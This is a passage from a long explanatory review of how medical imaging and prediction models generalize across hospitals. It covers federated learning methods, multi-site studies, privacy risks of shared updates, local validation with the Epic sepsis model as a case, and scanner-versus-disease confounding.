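The standard method came from Google, which wanted to train models on the photos and typed text on people's phones without collecting them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called it federated averaging. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. A central server coordinates the work in rounds:

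1. The server sends the current weights to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own images, starting from those weights.
3. Each site sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them, counting each site in proportion to its number of images, and begins the next round.

If site $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ images and returns weights $w^k_{t+1}$ in round $t$, the new shared weights are

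$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can easily produce a useless network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but made fewer errors than either network alone when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging restarts every site from the same weights in each round.

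Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which sets how strongly a bright shadow raises the predicted risk. Site A has 300 patients, and its best weight is 2. Site B has 100 patients and a scanner that makes shadows fainter, so its best weight is 6. Let the average errors at the two sites be

$$F_A(w) = \tfrac12 (w-2)^2, \qquad F_B(w) = \tfrac32 (w-6)^2$$

The error over all 400 patients is $0.75\,F_A + 0.25\,F_B$, which is smallest at $w = 4$.

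The server starts with $w = 0$. Each site takes one training step, which moves the weight downhill by 0.2 times the slope of that site's error. The slope is −2 at site A and −18 at site B, so A returns 0.4 and B returns 3.6. The server averages these to get $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 3.6 = 1.2$. The weight is 2.04 after the second round and 2.63 after the third, and it keeps approaching 4. With one step per round, the result is the same as training on all 400 patients on one computer.

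### Why unlike sites pull the average apart

Taking one step per round requires many messages. McMahan and colleagues let each site take many steps before replying, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But in the example, if each site trains until it can improve no further, A always returns 2 and B always returns 6, so the average is 3 in every round and never reaches 4. With five steps per round, it settles at about 3.3. This happens because the server weights each site by its number of patients and ignores how steeply the error rises at site B.

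Researchers call this client drift, where a client is a participating site. It gets worse as sites become less alike, and in a real network it can also make training slow or unstable.

One repair, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced it. In round $t$, each site minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

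where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If both sites in the example train to the end in every round, the weight settles at 3.33 with $\mu = 1$ and at 3.83 with $\mu = 10$. The stronger penalty gets closer to 4 but takes longer, because each round closes only 13% of the remaining gap, compared with 56% for the weaker one.

*SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects the direction of each training step instead. Each site keeps a running estimate $c_k$ of the slope of its own error, and the server keeps the average of these, $c$. A site whose slope is $g_k$ follows the corrected slope

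$$g_k + c - c_k$$

At $w = 4$, the slope is 2 at site A and −6 at site B, and their patient-weighted average is 0. Site A's corrected slope is $(w-2) + 0 - 2 = w - 4$, and site B's is $3(w-6) + 0 + 6 = 3(w-4)$. Both are zero at 4, so no amount of local training pulls the model away from the best shared weight. The correction requires each site to store its estimate between rounds and doubles the amount of numbers in each message.

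*FedBN* (2021) deals with images that look different at each site. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which put each feature on a standard scale. For a feature value $x$, the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{x - m}{s} + \beta$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the feature's average and spread, and the model learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. A scanner that makes every image brighter changes $m$, so an average of $m$ across sites may fit none of them. In FedBN, each site keeps its own normalization layers, and the server averages everything else. This is a little like running ComBat inside the network.

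FedBN solves the problem for the sites that train the model, but leaves open which normalization layers a hospital should use if it joins later or only wants to use the model. The hospital could use the average of the other sites' layers, copy those of a similar hospital, or compute $m$ and $s$ from its own images. Computing $m$ and $s$ needs no diagnoses, but at a hospital with many sick patients it could remove part of the disease's effect, as ComBat can. The hospital would also still need values for $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which come from training on labelled images.

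Other decisions about how to run the training may matter more than the choice between these methods. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) found this for models that predict death in hospital from health records.

### COVID-19 patients at 20 institutions

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes one of the best-known medical federations. Twenty institutions on four continents trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen support emergency patients would need 24 and 72 hours later. The inputs were a chest X-ray and about 20 facts from the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The organisers recruited the institutions between March and May 2020 and published the model by the end of October.

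The sites differed widely. The paper's supplement lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site, and the share of patients who tested positive for the virus ranged from 4.9% to 100%. The five largest sites supplied 70% of the 16,148 cases, so they had most of the influence on the average. The sites did not harmonize their images. The team trained only the part of the model that combined the X-ray with the patient's record, and kept the pretrained image layers fixed because batch normalization had made federated training unstable.

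Dayan and colleagues compared the federated model with models that each site trained alone. For the 24-hour prediction, the single-site models had an average AUC of 0.795 on their own site's test patients and 0.667 on the test patients of all sites, while the federated model's average was 0.920. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the smallest site had about 17 cases for training and five for testing, and no model could do well with so little data. The study did not pool the data, so we don't know how close the federated model came to one trained on pooled data.

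The team also tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training, where its average AUC was 0.944 for 24 hours and 0.924 for 72 hours. At the largest of the three, it identified 95.0% of patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours, with a specificity of 88.2%. These hospitals had different patients from the training sites, and some of the test patients arrived months after training ended. But the hospitals shared an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, and the model scaled its record data using statistics from that same group. The test is therefore weak evidence of how EXAM would perform at a hospital in another country or with different record-keeping.

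*Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* separated training from testing more clearly, though with only 132 patients. Three hospitals in Hong Kong trained the model, and the researchers tested it on four datasets from mainland China and Germany.

### Brain tumours at 71 sites

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger federation for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer that affects about three in 100,000 people. The model outlines the tumour on MRI scans, which helps doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy. The study included 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but six of those sites, with 590 patients, took no part in training. The other 65 sites had 5,724 patients, and each site held back a fifth of its data for validation.

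The researchers compared the final model with the starting model, which they had trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites. They scored both with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On validation patients from the participating sites, the starting model averaged 0.66 across the three tumour regions. The final model scored 33% higher for the tumour core, the part that surgeons remove, and 16% higher for the whole tumour. At the six outside sites, the gains were 27% and 16%.

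This is good evidence that a model trained on thousands of patients beats one trained on 231, and that most of the gain carried over to hospitals outside the federation. It is weaker evidence that adding ever more sites helps. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites, did not differ significantly on scans from the outside sites from the final model, which used more than twice as many patients. The four largest sites also each continued training the starting model on only their own data, and the four models' combined predictions were about as good as the full federation's. Pati and colleagues suggest that the four models kept some of the variety in the public data used to train the starting model. They add that the intermediate model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts, which left little room for improvement.

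The sites had first made their data more alike, so this was not a test of variety alone. They all used the same software to align scans to a standard brain, resample them to one-millimetre voxels and remove the skull. The organisers also gave every site detailed instructions for outlining tumours.

The six outside sites were those that expected to join late, so they are probably a fairer sample than sites chosen for their good results. But they still belonged to the same research network and followed the same instructions.

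### Federated, pooled and single-site training

Researchers who have all the data can measure how much performance federated training loses by comparing it with pooled training. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues did this for brain tumours in *Federated learning in medicine* (2020). *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reports that their federated model reached 99% of the pooled model's performance.

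A broader review, *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), supports this with some exceptions. It covers 8,149 comparisons from 160 articles, mostly about federated learning. Decentralized training had a higher AUC than single-site training in 82% of comparisons. Pooled training had a higher AUC than decentralized training in only 51%, about what chance would give, but it had higher accuracy in 78% and a higher Dice score in the same share. Diniz and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to calibration, which fits the pattern that differences between sites disturb calibration more than AUC. When pooled and decentralized training both scored at least 0.80, the median advantage of pooling was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Each article supplied about 51 comparisons on average, so the results are far from independent, and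 studies in which federated learning failed are less likely to be published.

Most of this research also took place on a single computer. Shi and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of cancer imaging and found that half split a dataset into artificial hospitals, while 32 kept real hospitals' data separate but simulated the exchange. Only six ran between real institutions, and only 12 tested the model on independent outside data.

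In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) describe one of several real deployments in Germany. They connected six university hospitals to train a model that outlines disease on lung CT scans. They compared it with models from single hospitals and with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models and need no repeated exchange of weights. The federated model ranked first in every comparison, including at hospitals left out of its training. The ranking combined several measures, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

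In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) used 8,104 heart CT scans from eight German hospitals to help plan the replacement of narrowed heart valves. For this, doctors need to locate points on the valve, the openings of the coronary arteries and a thin wall called the membranous septum, and to outline calcium deposits. Few of the scans had labels, and not every hospital had labelled every structure.

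The researchers first trained a separate convolutional network, a U-Net, for each type of label, across the hospitals that had that label. These networks then labelled the unlabelled scans. The researchers trained a larger network, SWIN-UNETR, on the U-Nets' predictions (a technique called distillation) and then on the human labels. The table shows results at hospitals that took no part in training. Lower millimetre errors and higher Dice scores are better.

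| Model | Training | Error for valve and artery points | Error for septum points | Dice score for calcium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | One hospital | 4.27 mm | 4.30 mm | 0.64 |
| U-Net | Federated | 3.75 mm | 3.75 mm | 0.39 |
| SWIN-UNETR | One hospital | 4.89 mm | 4.06 mm | 0.47 |
| SWIN-UNETR | Federated | 3.98 mm | 3.30 mm | 0.69 |
| SWIN-UNETR | Federated, with distillation | 3.54 mm | 3.29 mm | 0.67 |

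Federated training reduced the errors in every comparison of points, usually by about half a millimetre to a millimetre, though the errors varied by around 2 mm or more from scan to scan. For calcium, it greatly improved one network but made the other, a U-Net, much worse. The U-Net's Dice score also fell at the hospitals that had helped to train it, from 0.71 to 0.50, so a hospital that joins a federation can end up with a worse model than it could have built alone.

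Studies based on health records and laboratory results, which can include more sites, suggest that small hospitals gain most. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data on 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated learning raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, which needs less data. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) linked two large Dutch population studies, which raised the c-statistics only from 0.728 to 0.739 and from 0.783 to 0.787.

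*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that model performance improved at 24 of 25 English blood-donation centres, and that the centres with the weakest models gained most (a correlation of −0.74). Chance probably explains part of that correlation, because a centre whose own model scored badly through bad luck will appear to gain from almost any new model.

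In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), Burkhart, Solo and colleagues trained models on 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems. Federated training nearly matched pooled training within five to ten rounds, but pooled training was only modestly better than training on all of one system's own data. This advantage shrank as each system's own data grew, so for a large hospital, using other sites' data may not be worth the effort. A small hospital, or one with no data, has more to gain. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), the AUC gain from federation at 26 clinics outside the training group grew from 0.041 with three training sites to 0.097 with 50.

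### Pooling, augmentation and foundation models

Where hospitals can agree to share their data, pooling it is simpler than federated training, and it lets researchers look at the images when something goes wrong. Germany's university hospitals have built a network that supports both. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* describes a node for federated training at each of the 38 hospitals and a secure central store for datasets they can pool. Neither approach guarantees that the model will work elsewhere, and *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* calls central collection of diverse data only a partial answer to failures at unseen hospitals.

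Developers can also imitate variety with data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. Each time the software shows the model an image, it might rotate it, blur it, add noise or change its brightness and contrast, while keeping the same label. If $T$ is a random alteration, $f$ the model and $\ell$ the error on one image, training minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(f(T(x)),\,y\big)$$

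over all images $x$ with labels $y$ and all alterations $T$. A model that relied on absolute brightness would make errors whenever $T$ changed the brightness, so training discourages that. The developers of EXAM used rotations, changes of scale and shifts in intensity. SynthSeg, the brain-measuring software that did well without harmonization, takes the idea much further by learning from artificial images.

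Augmentation costs little and needs no data from other hospitals, but it covers only the differences developers think of and can imitate. Random contrast changes do not reproduce the effects of every scanner's processing software, and altering images does not change the case mix or the standard radiologists used to label them. Augmentation can also remove real signs of disease. For example, enough blur will hide the tiny calcium specks that can indicate breast cancer, but the image will still be labelled "cancer".

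Foundation models are the newest version of this approach. Labelled images are scarce, but hospitals have many unlabelled ones. Developers can pretrain a large model on images from many hospitals, for example by hiding part of each image and training the model to fill it in. They hope the model learns features of anatomy and disease that hold across scanners. A hospital or company then trains a small additional part for its own task, which takes far fewer labels than training a whole model.

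This approach also suits federated learning. Shi and colleagues describe methods that freeze most of a foundation model's weights and train only small added components, such as adapters or prompts, so the sites exchange a small fraction of the model's parameters. One such method, Fed-GPL, trains a component that generates a separate prompt for each patient.

The case for foundation models depends on features learned from many hospitals also working at a new one. The brain MRI tests by Luu and Tuchinov showed that they may not, but Tölle and colleagues found some evidence that they do in a narrower task. They took the networks they had trained to plan valve replacements, retrained only the last layer to outline the coronary arteries, and tested them on a public dataset. SWIN-UNETR, which had learned from the unlabelled scans of all eight hospitals, generalized better than the U-Net.

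### What a federation costs

A federation needs agreements and staff as well as software. Bujotzek and colleagues advise organisers to find interested doctors and engineers at each hospital, then settle who owns the resulting model and who gets scientific credit, before training starts. Pati and colleagues had to satisfy each site's security officers, test every network connection and answer many emails. They expect such work to remain a "huge roadblock" without tools to automate it.

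Hospital firewalls block many of the connections that federated software needs. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a federation for children's radiotherapy between Heidelberg and Utrecht. The two sites could not communicate directly, so Heidelberg uploaded its weights to a cloud storage service, and a program in Utrecht collected them and passed them to the server. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* offers public code for connecting German hospitals behind their firewalls. Slow sites also delay the others, because the server usually waits for every site's weights before averaging them. Shi and colleagues mention a federation for melanoma slides in which experiments took several days.

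Labels are harder to check when nobody can see the other sites' data. In the brain tumour federation, Site 48 had drawn some tumour outlines wrongly, which the organisers discovered only after training, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores. The site had 46 patients and probably did little harm, but a large site with the same mistake could have damaged the shared model. Tölle and colleagues checked labels without seeing the scans by comparing the distances between labelled points across hospitals, which can reveal a misplaced point on a heart valve. They also had every hospital's annotators label the same public scans to measure how much they disagreed.

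Consistent labels can also measure the wrong thing. EXAM learned from the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution. A model trained on those patients partly predicts what the hospital will do, which may differ from what the patient needs.

Keeping the images at home does not fully protect patients, because the updates can reveal them. Take a simple model that computes a risk $p$ from a patient's data $x$ using a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. If a site takes one training step on one patient with label $y$, the changes it sends to the server are

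$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(p-y)\,x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,(p-y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the patient's data, exactly. In practice a site sends the combined effect of many patients on a network with millions of weights, which makes reconstruction much harder, though McMahan and colleagues warned from the start that it remained possible. A hospital with only a few dozen patients is more exposed than one with thousands.

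Sites can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to their updates. This limits what anyone can learn about a single patient but usually makes the model less accurate. Sites can also encrypt their updates so that the server can average them without reading them, but this slows training, and the finished model can still reveal something about its training data. Dayan and colleagues found that sites could share only the largest 25% of their weight changes with little loss of performance. This reduces what an attacker sees but offers no formal privacy guarantee.

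In *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026), a simulated attack on a federation with data from three hospitals did not recover the patients' data, but a better attack might succeed. Of the 68 cancer-imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, 36 used no privacy protection beyond keeping the data at the original sites.

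## Third view: test the model at every site, and keep testing

Harmonization and training on many sites are both meant to produce a model that will work at a new hospital. Supporters of a third view doubt that anyone can guarantee this in advance. They think each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it as long as it is in use.

### Why a pass elsewhere settles little

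The main text of this view is a two-page letter by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). Developers usually validate a model internally, then externally on one or a few datasets. Researchers should then study whether the model improves care, but they rarely do, so external validation becomes the last check before hospitals start using the model.

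Youssef and colleagues argue that testing a model on an outside dataset is a poor last check. Researchers tend to pick outside datasets because they are available, and those datasets may not represent the hospitals where a company will sell the model. A dataset also covers only one period, while patients, scanners and treatments keep changing. A high AUC doesn't make a model useful either, because the benefit depends on what staff do with the output, which differs between hospitals and even between teams.

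The argument is most persuasive for models that use information about how a hospital delivers care, which the letter calls operational inputs. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, since patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much across those cities. Their longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), cites a test of a model that predicts death at 179 American facilities, where differences between the facilities significantly affected its performance.

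An image contains less operational information than a patient's record, so the argument is somewhat weaker for imaging. It still applies, because a model can pick up such information from the image, as the hip fracture model from Mount Sinai did.

In their letter, Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation, which means testing a model at each site before deployment and again at intervals. They borrow the idea from software companies, whose engineers routinely monitor their models and update them when performance drops.

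### Whether outside tests still matter

Van Calster and colleagues, writing in the same year, start from almost the same premise. They reject the label "externally valid" and add that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated. They also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model and suggest monitoring it afterwards. But they want more external validation, while Youssef and colleagues want to replace it and suggest in their preprint that it may not be necessary.

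Much of the disagreement is about what outside tests are for. Youssef and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues both object to treating one or two such tests as certifying a model. Van Calster and colleagues also question the rule at some journals that every new model must come with an external validation, because it tempts researchers to report one favourable setting. They want tests at many sites, which show how much performance varies. Good, consistent results in tens of varied places would be reassuring, they write, but would not guarantee that the model works at the next hospital.

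Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument. A hospital choosing between several products can't run a full trial of each, but results from other hospitals help it draw up a shortlist. They also help it interpret its own results. If a model's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90 at thirty other hospitals, an AUC of 0.97 in a small local test is probably partly luck, which the hospital couldn't tell from its own test alone.

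Youssef and colleagues are right, though, that outside results can't replace a local test, even if the model has already passed at a hospital with similar patients. They argue that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two patient populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

### From stored data to stop rules

A hospital that follows this approach decides what would count as a pass before testing the model, because staff who have already seen the results may be tempted to accept them. Van Calster and colleagues criticise two common criteria: an AUC above 0.7 or 0.8, and a confidence interval that includes the developer's reported AUC. Almost any model will meet the second criterion in a test with few patients, because the interval will be wide. More useful criteria concern the decision at hand, such as the sensitivity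 at the chosen threshold and the number of alerts that staff can handle in a day.

The hospital then runs the model on stored scans from patients who have already been diagnosed. A computer can process several years of scans in a short time. But old scans may come from equipment the hospital has since replaced, and the selection can leave out awkward cases that turn up in daily work.

The next step is silent mode, in which the model runs on current patients and the hospital records its output without showing it to the staff who treat them. Once the diagnoses are known, the hospital compares them with the recorded scores. Silent mode tests the model on the hospital's current patients and equipment, and tests the connections between computer systems, without affecting anyone's treatment. Youssef and colleagues would also adjust the model during this period, in which case the hospital needs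 new patients for the final test.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in Canada. The platform runs imaging models inside a hospital. One model, CathEF, estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray videos of the coronary arteries. The team first ran it silently, then showed its results to doctors, and then monitored its use. In 207 patients at two heart centres, it had an AUC of 0.84 for detecting reduced pumping and 0.90 for a more severe reduction. It did worse when the ultrasound scan used as the reference came more than two days later. The heart may have changed in the meantime, so some of the apparent errors could come from the reference.

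Kadoury and colleagues also found problems that AUCs would not reveal. Over about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 runs by CathEF and two other models failed, in each case because the imaging study contained no images of the kind the model needed. The team audited other models that were awaiting deployment and had not reached doctors. It found missing files and one model whose documentation named the wrong type of scan.

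If the silent test meets the criteria, the hospital can start using the model in patient care. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?*, a framework for radiology departments, includes a limited trial before full deployment, so that problems affect fewer patients.

Tests after deployment are harder to interpret because staff now act on the model's output. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a useful model can make its own predictions less accurate. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating. Without action, 20 of them would deteriorate. If the alerts help staff prevent half of these cases, only 10 will, and the model will appear to overstate the risk twofold.

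Staff feedback is not a reliable substitute for testing. Doctors in Montreal rated 14.9% of the reports they received from the models, and 78.1% of their ratings were positive. But they looked at flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating the 78.1% as a measure of accuracy.

Finally, the hospital needs stop rules, which set out in advance what results will lead it to switch the model off and who can make that decision. In the Canadian system, if the model's performance differs too much between groups of patients, it goes back to silent mode for retesting. If the problem persists, the hospital withdraws the model or returns to an earlier version.

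### The Epic sepsis model

Supporters of local testing often cite a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record software is used by more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high.

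Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, though Youssef and colleagues give the lower figure as 0.73. When researchers at Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital, the AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It still missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases.

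The two AUCs differ partly because the Michigan team also changed the definition of sepsis, so they are less clear evidence about sites than they seem. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

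A later study strengthened the suspicion that the model's scores followed doctors' decisions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a patient could score highly because a doctor already suspected an infection.

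*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a network of nine hospitals, the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

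Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. They compared the systems using, for each one, the threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

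| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of all patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The old version ran silently at the same time, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. These figures are better evidence of differences between sites than the original Michigan study, because the researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere. The new version did better at every site.

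Hospitals that adopt the new version still can't copy each other's thresholds. Catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 14 at Michigan, so MetroHealth's threshold would catch a smaller share of cases at Michigan. The workload differs too. Both sites had about 270 visits a day during the study, but at 60% sensitivity the model would have flagged roughly 50 patients a day at Michigan, about seven of whom had sepsis, and roughly 14 a day at MetroHealth, about three of whom had it.

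Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the model would have given a usable warning for only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients at that threshold.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from fitting the model to each site. Epic had also changed the type of algorithm and addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, and no site ran the new version without the local adjustment. Staff also saw the new version's alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, and this would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed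 in line with past years and the hospitals had already used the old version's alerts. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

The results of even a good local test depend on how the hospital defines the condition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a model trained in one American health system. Its AUC, share of correct alerts and warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

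The Epic model also shows why hospitals should repeat their tests. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, although they had fewer patients. More alerts don't prove that the model was failing, because the remaining patients may have been sicker. But a hospital could not have used a test from 2019 to find out which explanation was right.

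### What professional bodies and regulators ask

Many hospitals have not followed this advice. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's model, and 95 were using the second.

Radiologists have gone further than most. In May 2026, the Council of the American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body for US radiologists, approved a practice parameter for imaging AI that the college wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The college asks imaging departments to set up a group to oversee AI and keep a list of every tool in use, with its version and purpose. It also asks them to test each tool locally before deployment, monitor it for drift and safety problems, and define rules for when to stop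 using it. An earlier text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* already advised agreeing on measures of acceptable performance before the local test begins.

The college intends the parameter as guidance, not as a legal standard of care, but accreditation may give it more force. On 1 December 2026, the college announced an accreditation programme for departments that use AI, which will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The college will assess local testing, continuous monitoring, staff training, security and governance. It needs a practice parameter and enough expert reviewers before it can accredit anyone, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

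The US Food and Drug Administration mainly regulates the makers of medical AI and requires them to supply instructions describing how a product performed in tests before clearance. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology said in 2024 that hospitals must test even cleared products locally, according to *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Some rules and guidance address hospitals directly. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organizations that use high-risk AI to follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system operates. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that recommends monitoring the quality of AI tools after they are introduced. Such monitoring is less demanding than testing a tool on the hospital's own patients against criteria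 set in advance.

### The burden on small hospitals

The main objection to the third view is that small hospitals can't do this much testing. The college's guidance describes roles for radiologists, medical physicists, computer staff, data scientists and lawyers, and a small hospital may have no data scientist at all. Kadoury and colleagues found daily operations harder than the work on the models. Every site needed its own connection to the hospital's image archive and network, and access to graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory. Of their six sites, only the two heart centres had enough prospective use to report, and the other four mainly analysed past scans. A small hospital also sees few cases of any one disease, and may take years to reach the 100 to 200 that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a rule of thumb for a validation study.

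A strict rule might therefore leave small hospitals without AI. That would be a loss if the tools work, since hospitals with few specialists may have the most to gain from them.

One reply is that hospitals can share the work. Under the text that went to the American College of Radiology's Council, one person may fill several roles, and a department may rely on its parent organization, the vendor or a regional partnership for others. The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry for comparing results between departments, and offers a calculator that predicts how a commercial tool will behave at a given disease prevalence. The calculator can help a clinic avoid the prevalence trap without collecting any data, but it can't predict scanner effects, so it doesn't replace a test on the clinic's own images.

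Much of the work also comes with setting up the first model. In Montreal, once the system for CathEF was in place, adding a second heart model took only a change of settings. Kadoury and colleagues have released their software publicly, so other hospitals do not have to write their own, though each would still have to install and maintain it.

Youssef and colleagues reply that even a little local data can help. They cite a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Its developers adjusted it for COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. This is evidence that developers can improve a model with a small dataset, but not that they can use one to tell whether the model is safe.

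Skipping the test doesn't remove the work either. A poor alert system wastes staff time, and its missed diagnoses may harm patients. At Michigan, staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

So far, large organizations seem to have done the most to adopt formal quality assurance. In 2024, the American College of Radiology began a voluntary scheme to recognize departments that oversee their AI tools. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined, an average of about 44 each. A small hospital in such a system can use the system's experts and equipment, an option that independent hospitals lack. The accreditation pilot will be a better test of the replies to this objection if some of its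 ten sites are small and independent.

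## Can scanner effects be separated from real differences between patients?

Harmonization should remove the differences that scanners cause and keep the differences between patients. This requires telling the two apart, which is impossible in some datasets no matter how many scans they contain.

### One gap, three explanations

Suppose site A scans 100 people with dementia and site B scans 100 healthy volunteers. One region of the cortex is 2.40 mm thick on average at site A and 2.50 mm at site B. Each row of this table gives an explanation that fits the gap exactly.

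| Explanation | Offset of scanner A relative to B | Effect of dementia | Average at A | Average at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scanners differ | −0.10 mm | 0 | 2.40 mm | 2.50 mm |
| Only the people differ | 0 | −0.10 mm | 2.40 mm | 2.50 mm |
| Scanner A hides half of the disease effect | +0.10 mm | −0.20 mm | 2.40 mm | 2.50 mm |

Write $\gamma$ for the scanner's offset and $d$ for the effect of dementia. The measurements give only their sum:

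$$\gamma + d = 2.40 - 2.50 = -0.10$$

The gap between the sites gives one equation with two unknowns, the scanner effect and the disease effect. Scanning ten thousand people at each site would estimate their sum more precisely but would not separate them. ComBat can't separate them either. Its regression includes a variable for site and, if researchers want to protect the disease effect, one for diagnosis. Here the two variables are identical, so the regression has no unique solution. If the researchers leave diagnosis out, ComBat removes the whole gap, whichever row of the table is true.

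*Site effects how-to and when*, a review of methods for brain imaging, explains that correcting too much for scanner effects removes real differences between patients, while correcting too little leaves some scanner effects in the data. The remaining effects make the disease harder to detect and models less likely to work at other sites.

### Breaking the tie
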